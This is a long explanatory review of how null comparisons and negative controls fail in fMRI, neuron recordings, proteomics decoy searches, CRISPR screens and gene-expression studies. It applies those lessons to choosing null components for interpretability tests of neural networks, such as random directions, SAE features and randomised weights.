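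The packages miscalculated how large a cluster noise can produce. Their formula assumes that the correlation between two points in the brain falls with distance along a Gaussian curve, which drops quickly towards zero. An earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), measured the correlation in the resting scans and found a much longer tail. Noise in distant voxels rose and fell together more than the formula allowed, so chance clusters were larger than expected. A loose initial threshold probably makes this worse because it produces larger clusters, which depend more on correlations at long distances. The formula also assumes that the noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain, and it isn't.

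The permutation test avoids both assumptions by building its null distribution from the scans. To compare two groups, it repeatedly reassigns people to the groups at random and records how large the clusters get. Each scan stays intact, so the noise keeps its real spatial structure. The test's error rate was close to 5% in all the two-group comparisons.

It did less well at testing for activity shared within a single group, where Cox and colleagues noted error rates of up to 40%. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, traced these errors to the null data. In one set of scans, the signal around a large vein happened to correlate with the imaginary task in many people. Although this wasn't a response to a task, the group shared it, so the data were not truly null. The effect cancelled out when the researchers compared two groups. After they removed such artefacts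 and switched to a two-sided test, the error rate for single groups fell to about 5% as well.

### How many studies were affected?

The original paper said that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the entire literature, and newspapers repeated the number. Nichols soon regretted it. In a post on the NISOx blog, *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), he estimated that about 15,000 papers had used corrected cluster tests, and that only about 3,500 of these had used the loose threshold. He also estimated that 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple comparisons at all, the mistake that the salmon illustrated. The journal at first declined to print a correction, but then agreed. In 2018 Nichols and his two coauthors put the number of papers with the loose threshold at about 2,500 out of 23,000.

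Flandin and Friston, in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that the cluster formula is an approximation for strict thresholds and was already well known to fail at loose ones. They also objected that everyone in a group had the same imaginary task schedule, so the "false" activity might reflect something that people really did at the same moments. Eklund and colleagues therefore gave each person a different random schedule, and the error rates were no lower. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, pointed out that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample the scans. An error rate measured on null data therefore applies only to the exact pipeline used, including routine steps such as resampling.

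*Reevaluating "cluster failure" in fMRI* (Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada, 2017) looked at the false discovery rate instead, which matters more to a reader of the old papers. It used scans from real tasks to check which clusters would survive a permutation-based test with a 5% FDR limit. Nearly all the clusters found with the strict threshold survived. Clusters found with the loose threshold survived reliably only if their original corrected p-value was below 0.00001. This was a small reanalysis, and Eklund and colleagues warned that the cut-off might not apply to other studies. But it shows that a method with a poor error rate on null data can still produce mostly true findings where there are strong effects.

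All three software packages now support permutation tests for group studies. AFNI's maintainers also added a noise model with a longer tail, which lowered the error rates in their simulations but left some above 5%.

### Signals that drift over time

Firing rates often drift over minutes or hours, and so does behaviour. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of a mouse that sees images mostly on the left for about 100 trials, and then mostly on the right. If the electrode slips and loses a neuron after those trials, the neuron will seem to respond to images on the left. A standard test treats this as 100 separate pieces of evidence, although the neuron's signal changed only once.

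*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) showed how large this effect can be. Meijer took public recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice and correlated each neuron's firing rate, minute by minute, with the price of Bitcoin at the time. The table shows the share of neurons with a significant correlation under different tests. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, a valid test should find a significant correlation in about 5% of neurons.

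| Test | Neurons "correlated" with Bitcoin |
|---|---|
| Standard correlation test | 70.5% |
| Standard test with Bonferroni's correction | 34.7% |
| Comparison with shuffled prices | 41.5% |
| Comparison with prices from other dates | 5.6% |
| Comparison with prices shifted in time | 4.2% |

Bonferroni's correction would have been enough for the salmon, but it fails here because the p-values themselves are wrong. Shuffling the minutes of the price series also fails, because it removes the slow trends that produce chance correlations. During a recording, the price might rise slowly and then fall, and some neurons' firing rates will do the same by coincidence. Almost every shuffled price correlates only weakly with these neurons, so the real price's correlation looks exceptional.

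The last two tests work better because their nulls drift too. Meijer compared the real price with 1,000 stretches of Bitcoin prices from other dates, and then with the same day's prices moved earlier or later. Ordinary FDR correction of the resulting p-values removed nearly all the remaining false findings, leaving 0.07% of neurons with the first method and none with the second.

Both methods come from *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020), which tested ten approaches on simulated neurons. The most reliable approach requires the experimenter to randomize one of the signals, for instance by choosing at random when images switch from left to right. The researcher then generates many alternative schedules by the same random rule and checks whether neural activity predicts the real schedule better than the alternatives.

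If the signal is something the animal does, such as running, researchers can instead pair the neural activity from each session with the behaviour from another. Harris recommends at least five sessions, recorded under the same conditions. If the sessions come from different animals, the animals may differ in both behaviour and recording quality, which could produce a correlation across sessions even if no neuron tracks the behaviour.

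When researchers have only one session, they can shift one signal in time relative to the other. In Harris's simulations, a cautious version of this test gave false positives in fewer than 3% of cases. The test is guaranteed to limit false positives only if one of the signals is stationary, meaning that it doesn't tend to change in a consistent way between the start and end of a session. An animal that always tires towards the end would break this condition. Some researchers move the end of the recording to the beginning to avoid losing data, but this creates a sudden jump where the two ends meet. The jump makes the shifted signal a worse predictor, and Harris found many more false positives with this method.

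Testing predictions on held-out data doesn't prevent false positives either. When Harris held out random time points, unrelated neurons appeared to predict behaviour in every simulation, because each held-out point was close in time to points in the training data. Holding out continuous blocks of trials still gave false positives in 54% of simulations for one kind of behaviour and 92% for another.

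### Rotated brain maps

The same problem occurs in space. Researchers often test whether two maps of the cortex match, such as a map of a gene's activity and a map of the tissue's thickness. According to *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*, nearby regions tend to resemble each other over distances of tens of millimetres. A map with hundreds of regions therefore contains far fewer independent measurements, and two unrelated maps can easily match by chance. Shuffling the regions would give too weak a baseline because it removes the resemblance between neighbours.

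The usual solution is a "spin test", as described in *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization*. Researchers project the cortex onto a sphere, rotate the sphere by a random amount, and give each region the value of whichever rotated region lands closest to it. They repeat this 1,000 times and compare the real match with the matches for the rotated maps. Each rotated map has the same values as the original and much the same smoothness, but with the values in the wrong places.

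Spin tests are now common, but they don't suit every question. *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes* used them to test whether simulated brain maps matched particular sets of genes. With some ways of scoring the match, several random maps appeared to match every gene set. These maps tended to correlate with genes in general, so any set of those genes would look related to them. Rotation preserves a map's smoothness, but it doesn't test whether one set of genes matches better than another.

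### What a null has to keep

All these errors came from comparing real data with a null that left out some feature of the data or the analysis. The uncorrected salmon analysis tested each voxel as if it were the only one, although it searched 8,064. The cluster formula left out the noise's long-range correlations, and shuffling destroyed the slow drift. A null needs to keep every step of the analysis and all the structure in the data except the effect that the study claims to find.

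Text also has this kind of structure. Suppose an SAE feature stays active throughout some film reviews and inactive throughout others. Sentiment also tends to stay the same within a review, so a coincidence in a few dozen reviews could make the two correlate across thousands of tokens. Shuffling the sentiment labels token by token would make that coincidence look significant. Swapping the labels between whole reviews would be a fairer test, because the labels would stay constant within each review.

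## What have genomics and proteomics learned from decoys and negative controls?

Most of the null tests in neuroscience were occasional checks on a method. Proteomics researchers, who identify the proteins in a sample, routinely use nulls to decide which findings to report. Geneticists also rely on nulls, though theirs are often real genes or stretches of DNA instead of invented ones. Researchers in both fields have used these controls long enough to learn how they fail.

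### Target-decoy search

A proteomics experiment cuts proteins into short chains of amino acids called peptides. A mass spectrometer breaks up the peptides and records the masses of the fragments as a spectrum. To identify the peptide behind each spectrum, software predicts the spectrum of every peptide in a database and picks the closest match. It usually returns a match even if the right peptide isn't in the database, so many matches are wrong.

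Target-decoy search estimates how many peptide matches are false. For each real peptide, or target, researchers add a decoy to the database by reversing or shuffling the target's amino acids, usually leaving the first and last in place. The enzyme that cuts the proteins does so after lysine (K) or arginine (R), so a decoy that ended in another amino acid would be easy to recognise. For example, the target FLAYRPK becomes the decoy FPRYALK. *A semi-supervised framework for diverse multiple hypothesis testing scenarios* (2024) explains that such a decoy has the same length, composition and ending as its target.

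The software searches targets and decoys together and gives each spectrum a single match. Every match to a decoy is wrong, so if wrong matches are equally likely to land on targets and decoys, the number of decoy matches above a cut-off estimates the number of wrong target matches. With 1,000 target matches and 10 decoy matches above the cut-off, about 10 of the target matches, or 1%, are wrong. The version with a proven guarantee adds 1 to the decoy count, as knockoff+ does.

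*A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy* (2015) calls this condition the Equal Chance Assumption. Its proofs also assume that wrong matches are independent, so where one lands doesn't affect where the others land. Target-decoy search had already become the standard method after 2007, although *Challenging targets or describing mismatches?* (2022) points out that no statistical theory at the time supported using invented variables to control the FDR. The Equal Chance Assumption has turned out to be easy to violate.

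### When software can recognise the decoys

Simple scoring formulas treat targets and decoys alike, but software that learns from data may not. Danilova, Voronkova and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in False Discovery Rate Estimation in Mass-Spectrometry-Based Peptide Identification*, found an example in Percolator, a popular program that learns to rescore matches. The enzyme that cuts the proteins doesn't cut after K or R if the next amino acid is proline (P), so it would leave the target FLAYRPK whole, but it should have cut the decoy FPRYALK after the R. Percolator counts such missed cuts. In a yeast dataset with 69,705 matches, 5,226 were to decoys with at least one missed cut, while no target match had any. Percolator gave those decoys lower scores, so too few of them passed and the estimated FDR was too low.

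Danilova and colleagues then trained a small neural network to tell the predicted spectra of targets from those of reversed decoys. Given one of each, the network ranked the target higher about 90% of the time. When they trained the network to separate two random groups of targets, the figure was only 54%. The decoys therefore differed systematically from the targets, even though they matched them in length, composition and ending.

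A scoring formula can exploit this difference. The researchers trained a standard formula to give targets high scores and decoys low scores. It then matched all 69,705 spectra to targets at an estimated FDR of about 7%, an implausibly good result that arose because the formula was biased toward targets.

One common check on software is to search two sets of decoys against each other and see whether the software favours either set. This check can't detect a bias between targets and decoys, because it involves no targets. Similarly, in interpretability, if two sets of random directions pass a test equally often, we still don't know whether irrelevant directions that the network learned would pass as often as random ones.

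Decoys can also resemble their targets too closely. The peptide FYDDENLTE and its reversed decoy FTLNEDDYE have identical predicted spectra, so a spectrum from the target scores equally well against the decoy. Some ways of counting decoys then overestimate the FDR. In data from a malaria parasite, 221 of 2,639 identified spectra had a target and its own reversed decoy as their two best matches. *Comparison of false-discovery rates of various decoy databases* (Lee, Park and Kim, 2021) also found that the FDR estimate can be too high or too low when the database contains many repeated peptides, because the numbers of distinct targets and decoys then differ.

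### When true findings bring false ones with them

*Target-Decoy Approach and False Discovery Rate* (Gupta, Bandeira and colleagues, 2011) describes a bogus program to show that a pipeline's estimated false discovery rate (FDR) can be too low even if the pipeline cannot tell decoys from targets. The program runs an ordinary search. For each peptide found, it then adds another peptide from the same protein, assigns it to an arbitrary unidentified spectrum and gives it the same score. If the ordinary search reported 1,000 targets and 10 decoys, this program would report 2,000 targets and 20 decoys. The estimated FDR would still be 1%, although about half of the findings would be invented.

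Gupta and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in X!Tandem, another popular program, which can search in two stages. The first stage keeps the proteins that seem to be present, and the second looks for more peptides among them. Because the first stage keeps more target proteins than decoys, wrong matches in the second stage land on targets more often than on decoys.

An interpretability pipeline could do the same thing. Suppose it finds a strong sentiment feature and then accepts weaker evidence for other features that fire alongside it. Some irrelevant features will pass only because of this weaker requirement. Scrambled features don't fire alongside the strong feature, so the weaker requirement never applies to them, and their pass rate will be too low.

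Gupta and colleagues concluded that when software can calculate accurate p-values for individual matches, researchers should use those p-values instead of decoys. However, interpretability studies often have no such p-values.

### Entrapment: a second set of nulls, hidden from the software

Researchers can use an entrapment experiment to check the FDR that the software reports, which may be wrong if the decoys mislead. They add sequences that can't be in the sample, for example from another species, and the software treats them as ordinary targets. The researchers then count how many of the added sequences it reports as matches. *Improved results in proteomics* describes an early version from 2009, which searched spectra from *E. coli* bacteria against a database that also contained plant and chicken sequences. These outnumbered the bacterial sequences 19 to 1, so about 95% of random false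 matches should have been to plant or chicken sequences.

With fewer added sequences, the arithmetic is less obvious. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, set out two formulas for it. Let $N_T$ be the number of original targets that the software reports, $N_E$ the number of entrapment sequences it reports, and $r$ the ratio of entrapment sequences to original targets in the database. The simplest estimate is

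$$\frac{N_E}{N_T + N_E}$$

This is a lower bound on the false share, because it counts only the errors that landed on entrapment sequences. Other errors landed on original targets. If wrong matches are equally likely to land on any sequence, there should be about $N_E/r$ of those, which gives the "combined" estimate:

$$\frac{N_E\,(1 + 1/r)}{N_T + N_E}$$

Suppose a program reports 1,000 peptides at a claimed FDR of 1%, and 8 of them are entrapment sequences from a set as large as the original database. We'd expect about 8 more errors among the original targets, so the combined estimate of the FDR is 1.6%. The entrapment sequences alone give 0.8%, which is below the claimed 1% but is only a lower bound.

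The combined estimate is calculated as if none of the peptides in the original database were in the sample. Some of them are, so the estimate tends to be too high, for much the same reason that setting $p_0$ to 1 is cautious. It can therefore support a program's claim, while the lower bound can only refute one. If the claimed rate lies between the two, the experiment is inconclusive. Wen and colleagues count that as tentative evidence against the program, since its developers ought to show that it works.

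Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 published entrapment analyses. Four wrongly used the lower bound as evidence that a program worked. Eight others used a formula that divides $N_E/r$ by $N_T$ alone, which usually underestimates the false share but can also overestimate it. Only three analyses were valid. Two of those also used the lower bound, but they had at least five entrapment sequences for every target, so the missing term was small.

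Wen and colleagues also introduced a tighter upper bound that pairs each target with its own shuffled entrapment sequence. To calculate it, they count every reported entrapment sequence once, then add one more if its paired target scored below the cut-off, or two more if the target was also reported but with a lower score than the entrapment sequence. To check both upper bounds, they searched spectra from a known mixture of 18 proteins, using a database in which castor bean peptides outnumbered peptides from the mixture 636 to 1. They knew that every reported castor peptide was false, and both bounds came very close to the actual share of false discoveries.

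They then tested real programs at a claimed FDR of 1%. Four established programs for the older kind of experiment, which aims to fragment one peptide at a time, seemed to stay within that limit. Three programs for a newer kind, which fragments many peptides at once and so produces mixed spectra, did not consistently stay within it. The table gives the range from the lower bound to the paired upper bound for two of the ten datasets.

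| Data | DIA-NN | Spectronaut | EncyclopeDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sample, peptides | 0.9–1.7% | 0.7–1.3% | 0.7–1.2% |
| Human sample, proteins | 2.1–2.6% | 2.0–3.0% | 6.7–9.1% |
| Single cell, peptides | 2.3–4.7% | 3.8–7.6% | not tested |
| Single cell, proteins | 2.0–3.5% | 3.0–5.6% | not tested |

For peptides, most results were inconclusive, and the clear failures were in the single-cell data. For proteins, Spectronaut failed on all ten datasets, DIA-NN on seven, and EncyclopeDIA on all four that the researchers could test. These errors can make a program look better than it is when programs are compared by how many peptides or proteins they report at "1% FDR". On the single-cell data, for example, DIA-NN reported 48% more peptides than it would have at a cut-off where the paired estimate was 1%.

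### Can shuffled nulls audit shuffled nulls?

These experiments use nulls at two levels. The software sets its cut-off using sequences labelled as decoys. The entrapment sequences aren't labelled for the software, so it can't use labels to treat them differently from other target sequences.

Wen and colleagues made most of their entrapment sequences by shuffling, and Madej and Lam object that this is circular when the decoys are shuffled too. If shuffled sequences attract fewer wrong matches than real ones, both sets will make the error rate look too low. Wen and colleagues agree that the objection has some merit, but reply that software often goes wrong by misusing the decoy labels, and that an entrapment set hidden from the software will reveal this even if it was built the same way as the decoys. The lower bound also assumes only that the entrapment sequences are absent from the sample,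 so the objection doesn't invalidate the failures found with it.

In tests on human samples, plant sequences gave similar results to shuffled ones. But neither kind reproduces the errors that occur when software misidentifies one peptide as a closely related one with a similar spectrum. With foreign sequences, there is also a risk that the sample is contaminated with material from the species that was supposed to be absent. Wen and colleagues found such contamination in a commonly used human dataset.

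An interpretability study could copy this design with two sets of scrambled features, using one to choose the cut-off and mixing the other into the real candidates without labels. If it reported 150 features at a claimed FDR of 10%, and 25 of them were hidden nulls, the lower bound would be 17% and the claim would probably be wrong. If only five were hidden nulls, the researchers would still have to add the errors expected among the real features before judging the claim. *ProjDIA*, a recent proteomics method, makes this distinction by reporting the raw share of entrapment sequences separately from the combined estimate.

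### The guide that does nothing is the wrong baseline

Geneticists use the enzyme Cas9 to find out what genes do. A short piece of RNA, called a guide, leads Cas9 to a matching stretch of DNA, which Cas9 cuts. In a CRISPR screen, researchers disable a different gene in each cell, let the cells grow for a few weeks, and count the guides to see which have become rarer. If the guides for one gene are much rarer, the cells probably need that gene to grow. Disabling a gene this way is much like ablating part of a neural network.

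The usual null is a non-targeting guide, which matches nothing in the genome. Morgens, Wainberg and colleagues (2017), in *Genome-scale measurement of off-target activity using Cas9 toxicity in high-throughput screens*, made 5,644 of these by scrambling real guides. Non-targeting guides don't cut DNA, so they don't control for the damage that cutting does to a cell even when it hits nothing important. The researchers therefore also made 6,750 "safe-targeting" guides, which cut stretches of DNA with no known function.

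Cells with safe-targeting guides grew more slowly than cells with non-targeting guides in every screen for growth genes (p < 10⁻²⁶). In one leukaemia cell line, at a 1% FDR limit, about 2,100 genes affected growth when non-targeting guides were the controls, and about 1,900 when safe-targeting guides were. If the 200 extra genes are false positives, they alone make up almost 10% of the longer list.

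A wrong baseline can bias p-values in either direction. When Morgens and colleagues looked for genes that affect how cells respond to the poison ricin, using non-targeting guides as the baseline made some p-values too small and others too large.

A single harmless cut is also not a fair match for every guide. Some cancer cells carry many copies of one stretch of DNA, and a guide that targets it makes many cuts at once. Other guides also cut at places that only resemble their target. *Mitigation of off-target toxicity in CRISPR-Cas9 screens for essential non-coding elements* found that these stray cuts caused the largest guide effects in its screens, so a study that followed up only its strongest hits would have picked mostly artefacts.

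In ablation and steering experiments, a control that barely changes the activations is like a CRISPR guide that never cuts DNA. A fair control has to disrupt the activations about as much as the intervention being tested, which is the reason to match steering vectors on norm.

### Negative-control genes

Geneticists also measure the activity of thousands of genes to compare, for example, tumours with healthy tissue. Measurements can differ because technicians processed the samples on different days or machines, which geneticists call a batch effect. Negative-control genes help detect batch effects. According to *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS*, a good control gene responds to the technical variation but hardly at all to the biology under study. If the measured activity of many such genes rises and falls together across samples, the cause is probably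 technical, and software can estimate the pattern and remove it from the measurements of the other genes.

It can be hard to find genes that don't respond. Researchers have traditionally used a few "housekeeping" genes that all cells need, such as ACTB and GAPDH, as controls, but *Selecting control genes for RT-QPCR using public microarray data* found genes with more stable expression across breast cancer samples. Similarly, Morgens and colleagues found that guides for a standard list of genes that cells supposedly don't need behaved differently from safe-targeting guides, possibly because cells do slightly need some of those genes.

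If a control does respond to the effect of interest, using it to remove batch effects may remove real biology as well. Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2015), in *Correcting gene expression data*, warn that this can also happen when the technical variation is correlated with the effect of interest, for instance if most of the tumours went through one machine. Using such a control to estimate the FDR makes the estimate too high. In the earlier example, 6 of 200 null features passed and the estimated false share was 20%. If ten more had passed because they did respond to sentiment, the estimate would have been 53%.

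Some geneticists therefore pick controls from the data. *Assessing and removing the effect of unwanted technical variations in microbiome data* used the roughly 1,000 kinds of microbe with the highest p-values, which showed the least sign of a biological difference. *A new normalization for Nanostring nCounter gene expression data* argues that a control gene is good enough if using it improves the results. Choosing controls this way may be reasonable for removing batch effects, but it would ruin an estimate of the FDR. Components that researchers chose because they failed the test will almost never pass it, so the estimate would be close to zero whatever the true rate.

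### Efron's empirical null

Researchers who run thousands of tests can also estimate the null distribution without choosing any controls. Geneticists often convert each gene's test result into a z-value. In theory, the z-values of irrelevant genes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Efron (2004), in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, proposed checking this against the data. If at least 90% of genes are irrelevant, nearly all the z-values close to zero come from irrelevant genes, so a bell curve fitted to the middle of the histogram estimates the actual distribution for irrelevant genes. Efron called this curve the empirical null.

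Efron applied the empirical null to a well-known study of 3,226 genes in breast tumours, seven from women with a mutation in the gene BRCA1 and eight from women with a mutation in BRCA2. The middle of the histogram of z-values had a standard deviation of 1.58, instead of the 1 assumed by the theoretical null. With the theoretical null, 35 genes stood out, all with z-values above 3.35 or below -3.35. We'd expect only two or three irrelevant genes to get that far if the standard deviation were 1, but about 110 if it were 1.58. With the empirical null, no gene stood out. Efron notes that there may still be real differences between the two kinds of tumour, but these tests are poor evidence for them.

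The correction can also have the opposite effect. In *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, Efron (2008) ran the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% limit on the breast cancer data and on a comparison of men with and without HIV.

| Study | Standard deviation of the empirical null | Findings with the theoretical null | Findings with the empirical null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.58 | 107 | 0 |
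| HIV | 0.75 | 22 | 180 |

Other researchers had used the breast cancer data to compare statistical methods, on the assumption that better methods would find more genes.

Efron traced part of the problem to correlations among the eight BRCA2 samples. The first four were correlated with each other, as were the last four, so the study had less independent evidence than expected from its sample size. Unrecorded differences between the women, such as age or general health, could also have widened the null distribution.

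Shuffling the samples between the two groups revealed none of this and gave almost exactly the theoretical curve. Shuffling had worked for comparing groups of brain scans because the people scanned were independent of one another. Here it broke up the blocks of correlated samples, and it would also have spread any hidden differences across both groups.

Even if every irrelevant gene follows the theory perfectly, correlation between genes can make many of them extreme in the same study. If correlation raises the standard deviation of their scores from 1 to just 1.10, more than twice as many fall below −3. Efron simulated studies with 2,700 irrelevant genes and 300 real effects. The FDP averaged 9.1%, below the 10% limit, but in any one study it depended strongly on the width of the middle of the histogram.

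Estimating the empirical null makes the standard error of the FDR estimate two or three times larger near the usual cut-off, and the method can give misleading results if far more than 10% of the candidates are real. It is still in use, and *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026) agrees that the theoretical null "appears to oversimplify reality".

Choosing a null also forces researchers to decide what counts as a finding. In a study of whether HIV drugs cause mutations, Efron estimated that 61% of the 444 combinations of drug and mutation site had no effect, 29% had small effects and 11% had large ones. The theoretical null is right if the small effects count as findings, but if they are too small to matter, they belong in the null, which then becomes wider. Interpretability researchers will face the same choice, since with enough text even a feature with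 a trivial link to sentiment will pass a significance test.

They could also use the empirical null to check their chosen nulls. If most features in a dictionary have nothing to do with sentiment, the scores of scrambled features should be about as spread out as the middle of the real features' scores. If the scrambled scores are much narrower, scrambling has probably removed something that gives irrelevant features high scores, and the estimated FDR will be too low.

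## Which parts of a neural network can serve as null components?

A proteomics researcher who adds castor bean peptides to a database can be fairly sure that none of them are in the sample. Interpretability researchers can rarely be that sure a component is irrelevant, because most of a network's active parts have at least a slight effect on most outputs. The parts that certainly do nothing, such as an SAE feature that never fires, tend to be too unlike the real candidates to show how often an irrelevant candidate would pass the test. Parts that resemble the candidates more closely may have the effect being tested for.

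The table lists the main options. Each represents a different null hypothesis, meaning a different way a finding could arise without the claimed effect.

| Null | How to build it | Null hypothesis | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random direction | Draw a direction with no preference for any part of the activation space | Any direction would score as well | It carries little of the activations' variance, so it may pass too rarely |
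| Covariance-drawn direction | Draw from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance, then fix the length | Any direction with typical variance would score as well | It may contain part of the real effect |
| Scrambled feature | Permute the coordinates of a feature's direction | Only the sizes of the coordinates matter | It is close to an isotropic direction |
| Shuffled feature | Permute a feature's activations across texts | Only how often and how strongly it fires matters | Shuffling by token breaks up long runs of activity |
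| Dead or near-dead feature | Pick a feature that never or hardly ever fires | The pipeline would pass a feature with almost no activity | Ablating it changes almost nothing, whatever the test |
| Real feature for another concept | Match it to the candidate on layer and activity | Any equally active feature would score as well | It may respond to both concepts |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign labels among texts and repeat the analysis | The activations have no link to the labels | Rejecting it doesn't show that the network learned the link |
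| Rotated activations | Apply one random rotation to all activations | The choice of axes or directions doesn't matter | Some tests give the same score after any rotation |
| Re-initialised block | Give one block of layers random weights | What this block learned doesn't matter | Later blocks receive inputs unlike any they were trained on |
| Fully randomised network | Give the whole network random weights | Nothing the network learned matters | Its activations still depend on the words in the text |

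*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests using partly trained checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. They test whether the rest of the training matters.

### The geometry of random directions

Random directions are the easiest null components to make. For example, we could draw them for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on this model, so we can ask how much a random direction would overlap with a dictionary of that size.

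The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a direction's squared cosines with the perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random direction each squared cosine averages 1/2,304. A random direction's cosine with any fixed direction averages zero, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.02.

Some of the 73,728 features will be closer than that by luck. With $m$ features in $d$ dimensions, the largest cosine is roughly

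$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}$$

which is about 0.1 here. Even the closest feature accounts for only about 1% of the random direction's squared length. A near-copy is practically impossible. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of 73,728 random directions having a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

A random direction is therefore very unlikely to match the sentiment feature by chance. But it still overlaps slightly with thousands of features, and these overlaps matter if the steering vector is long. If the vector is 50 times as long as a feature's usual activation, a cosine similarity of 0.02 with that feature's direction shifts the feature by its usual activation.

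Adding a long vector also shrinks the original content of the activation, because transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size. If we add a perpendicular vector three times as long as the original activation, the total becomes $\sqrt{10}$ times as long, and rescaling shrinks the original content to about 32% of its former size. Any large enough added vector therefore disturbs the output, whatever its direction, so a steering test that counts any change as a success will pass almost every null at high strength.

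Ablation has the opposite problem, because removing an isotropic direction may change too little. Activations vary much more along some directions than others. If $\Sigma$ is their covariance, the variance along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top \Sigma u$. For isotropic directions in Gemma, this averages 1/2,304 of the total variance, or 0.04%. Suppose that 23 of the 2,304 dimensions hold half of the variance. A direction drawn from the covariance would have about half of its squared length in those 23 dimensions, and would carry about 25 times as much variance as an isotropic one. Tigges and colleagues found that ablating random directions barely affected sentiment, but this may partly be because those directions carried so little variance.

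The choice between the two kinds of random direction can change how surprising a result looks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B often add vectors that point in partly opposite directions. For isotropic vectors in that model's 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below zero, which should happen less than once in a billion draws. When they instead drew vectors independently from each layer's actual outputs, a typical case was only about three standard deviations below the mean. If the cosines followed a bell curve, that would happen about once in 700 draws, so a study of 10,000 candidates would find more than a dozen such cases by chance.

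Covariance-drawn weights can be a harder or easier null to beat than isotropic ones, depending on which part of the SAE they replace. Korznikov and colleagues estimated the covariance from 100,000 tokens and trained SAEs with some weights fixed at random values. When they fixed the feature directions, the SAEs explained 57% of the variance in the activations with covariance-drawn directions and 43% with isotropic ones. When they fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, the SAEs explained only 11% with covariance-drawn weights and 48% with isotropic ones.

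Directions drawn from the covariance are also more likely to contain the effect under study. If sentiment were one of the 23 high-variance dimensions in our example, the cosines between these directions and sentiment would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 instead of 0.02. Some directions would pass because they do carry sentiment, which would make the estimated FDR too high.

### Nulls made from real features and labels

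Features that the SAE learned resemble the candidates more than random directions do, but dead features make poor null components. A dead feature never fires, so ablating it subtracts zero and it can't pass an ablation test. Using it as a null would make the error rate look too low, as would using a CRISPR guide that never cuts.

Near-dead features can also score too high. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* scored features by how much more common a word was where the feature fired than in the text overall. If a feature fires on only three of 30,000 tokens, and those are the only occurrences of a rare word, its score is 10,000. The features that first seemed most selective had top words that occurred only 3 to 29 times, so the study began to require that a word occur at least 60 times.

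The same study used ordinary features as controls in its ablation test. It matched each candidate feature with three others from the same layer that had similar firing rates and activation sizes but a different top concept. This rules out that ablating any equally active feature would have the same effect. However, a different top concept doesn't guarantee that a control is irrelevant, since a feature that fires most on the names of actors may also respond to praise.

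Researchers who shuffle the labels don't need to find irrelevant components. The components stay the same, including their lengths, firing rates and overlaps, but any link to the labels is now accidental. Researchers should swap the labels between whole reviews, not between tokens.

Shuffled labels can also produce null vectors for steering. A common steering vector is the average activation on positive reviews minus the average on negative ones. With shuffled labels, the two averages differ only by chance, and their difference points in approximately the same direction as a random vector drawn with the activations' covariance. This null vector is usually much shorter than the real one, so researchers need to rescale it before comparing the two.

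A null is useful only if building it removes something that the test measures. Rotating all the activations keeps their lengths and the angles between them, but spreads each neuron's information over many coordinates. This makes it a good null for the claim that individual neurons are special. It is not useful for testing an ordinary linear probe, because a probe with correspondingly rotated weights predicts just as well. *Null Controls* found the same problem with CKA, a common measure of how similar two sets of activations are. Rotating a proposed mapping between two models ruined the mapping but left the CKA score unchanged.

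### Networks with random weights

Randomised networks test whether a result depends on training. Re-initialising only some blocks keeps the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input, and these may already contain the answer. In *Dead Salmons*, for example, the embeddings of place names in a small Pythia model predicted much of the variation in the places' locations, and random blocks removed only part of that information. Randomising the whole network replaces the embeddings too, but different words still get different vectors, so a probe can learn which words tend to be positive.

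A randomised network is a poor guide to how often irrelevant components of a trained network pass a test, because it lacks the patterns that a trained network has learned. For example, a trained feature that has nothing to do with sentiment may track film titles or sentence length, which can correlate with sentiment.

A randomised network also supplies fewer independent nulls than it has components. If a study compares the best result in the trained network with the best in each randomised one, each randomised network counts as a single null, so 20 of them can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048. *Dead Salmons* points out that many such tests take little compute because they don't require retraining the model. But an SAE study needs a new SAE for every randomised network. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each of theirs on one A100, a data-centre GPU, so 20 would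 take about 240 hours.

### When a component that matters looks inert

A component isn't necessarily null just because ablating it changes nothing, since other components may compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts and measured the effect on the logit of the model's preferred next token, which is its raw score before conversion to a probability. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late layers that normally lowered the score lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes offset about 70% of the drop in the score.

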